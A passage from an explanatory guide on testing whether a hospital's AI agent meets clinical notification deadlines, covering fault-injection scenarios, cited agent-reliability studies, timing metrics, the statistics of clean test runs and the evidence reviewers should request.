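| Simulated clock: advance to 30 minutes after the notification, with no other events | The software checks deadlines only when an event arrives | No escalation by minute 25 after the notification, then one right after the next unrelated event |
| Silent tool: the messaging system accepts the notification but never confirms delivery | The software treats sending as delivery, or waits forever | A "sent" entry, no "delivered" entry, and no attempt through another channel by 7:29 |
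| Slow model: the model answers after 12 minutes | The standard message has to wait for the model | The standard message goes out after minute 12 instead of at 7:29 |
| Duplicate trigger: the same result arrives at minutes 0 and 4 | The second copy restarts the clock or opens a second obligation | Deadlines at minutes 10 and 14 for one result number, or two notifications |
| Restart: the software stops at minute 3 and starts again at minute 6 | The software loses the obligation or starts its timer afresh | No notification and no breach, or a standard message at 13:29 |
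| Clock jump: the wall clock moves back five minutes at minute 3 | The software measures elapsed time with the wall clock | The log shows the standard message at 7:29, but the test's own clock shows 12:29 |

In the last test, the agent's log shows no problem, but the message is five minutes late. Testers can detect the delay only with a second clock outside the system under test.

Joshi found several faults of this kind in Crewroom, a desktop program Joshi developed for running agents. In one test, Crewroom reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command kept running, completed its action and held up the agent for 45 seconds. If the hospital's software had the same fault, it could report that a notification had failed and send another, and the clinician would get both.

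In another test, the model's provider was overloaded. Crewroom displayed a ten-minute deadline but stopped after about 260 seconds because it reached a separate limit on retries. A test should therefore compare the actual stopping time with the displayed deadline and count the requests sent before stopping.

The worst time for a restart is just after the message is sent but before the log records it, because the restarted software finds no record of the message and sends a second one. Software that records an action before carrying it out, as Crewroom does, can find the unfinished entry after a restart and check the messaging system to see whether the message was sent. The hospital should repeat the restart test with the interruption before sending, between sending and logging, and after logging.

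### Making sure the fault really happened

Test software usually creates faults by sitting between the agent and its tools, where it can delay, change or drop a response. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a normal run and then repeats the run with one of 12 faults. After changing the agent, the developer can repeat the same fault to see whether the change helped. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with agents confidently using incorrect tool results. For timing tests, the recording must include how long each response took, or the repeated run will be faster than the original.

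*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, brief and intermittent faults. A brief fault tests whether the software retries. An outage longer than ten minutes tests whether the standard message gets through at all, and an intermittent fault can show whether retries use up the time.

Sometimes the planned fault never occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), this happened in 226 of 1,920 trials, often because the agent didn't call the tool that was supposed to fail. The researchers excluded those trials. Including them would have made the agents appear to handle faults they never encountered.

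The test software can also make an agent look late. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes moving more than 80 existing agent tests to a common platform. Reviewers found that the converted versions of four *Gaia2* tasks never produced the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out, whatever the agent did. A test log should therefore record when the trigger reached the agent and when the fault began.

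### What to measure

A single percentage of runs "on time" doesn't distinguish early actions from late ones, although an early escalation disturbs a colleague and a late notification can harm a patient. Five measures are more informative. The examples come from an invented test with 500 results, four of which the laboratory withdrew before delivery.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
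| Share late | Obligations discharged after the deadline or never, divided by all obligations that were due | 3 of 496, or 0.6% |
| Share early | Actions taken before the minimum delay was over, divided by all actions subject to that delay | 1 of 40 escalations, or 2.5% |
| Distribution of slack | Time left before the deadline when the discharge came; negative if late | Median 5:40; lowest 1% below 0:35 |
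| Fallback rate | Obligations discharged by the fallback action, divided by all that were discharged | 62 of 495, or 12.5% |
| False alarms | Alarms without a real breach, divided by all alarms | 2 of 5, or 40% |

One of the three notifications counted as late in the example never arrived. If the hospital divided by the number of notifications instead of the number of results, it would leave that case out and the share late would fall to 2 of 495. A missing notification has no time of discharge, so the slack figures should count it as worse than any that arrived late.

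The median slack is a poor measure of the risk, because breaches come from the slowest few cases. The tester needs the true times from the outside clock to count the monitor's false alarms and the breaches it missed.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent meets a deadline in 300 out of 300 test runs. If the true probability of a miss is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

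p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So after 300 clean runs, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. One miss in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

If the team finds a missed deadline and changes the software, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The runs should also resemble real work, because if the hospital repeats one easy case three hundred times, it learns only how the agent handles that case.

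The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but an outage affects many runs at once. Suppose the model's provider fails on one day in 30, and the agent misses every deadline on that day and none on other days. The true miss rate is 3.3%. If the team does all 300 runs on a single day, there is a 97% chance that it picks a day without an outage, sees no misses and concludes that the rate is below 1%. The 300 runs share the same provider, network and messaging system, so for this kind of failure they amount to one observation.

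Spreading the runs over 30 days, ten a day, helps but doesn't solve the problem. If outages occur independently each day, there is still a 36% chance of seeing none. Thirty days without an outage show with 95% confidence only that outages occur on fewer than about 9.5% of days, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 days without one. It is quicker to cause an outage on purpose and check that the standard message still arrives. That test doesn't measure how often outages happen, but their frequency matters much less if the fallback works without the provider.

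### What a reviewer should ask for

The developer's own tests are not enough. For 22 of the 30 design decisions on Joshi's list, Crewroom had passed a test of the central requirement. When Joshi then checked the program against a 30-item list, only 11 items held, while 14 failed and 5 remained untested. A reviewer should choose and run some of the tests independently, and ask for the following evidence before accepting that an agent meets its deadlines:

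- **The rules:** the requirement record and formula for each rule, with the example traces, the author's verdicts and an explanation of how the team settled each disagreement.
- **The time budget:** the result of the model check, including the search for deadlocks, and a list of every assumed maximum time with the measurements behind it.
- **The fault tests:** complete logs for all six faults, with times from an outside clock and proof that each fault occurred.
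- **An outage test:** a run in which the language model is unavailable for longer than the deadline and the fallback still arrives in time.
- **The measurements:** all five measures for each rule, with the numbers of cases behind the percentages and the reasons for any excluded runs.
- **The sample:** the number of runs, the days and times of day they cover, and the highest miss rate they still allow at 95% confidence.
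- **The version tested:** the exact model, provider, agent program and settings, and a list of the changes that would require new tests.
- **The people:** measured response times for the clinicians who have to answer, including nights and weekends.
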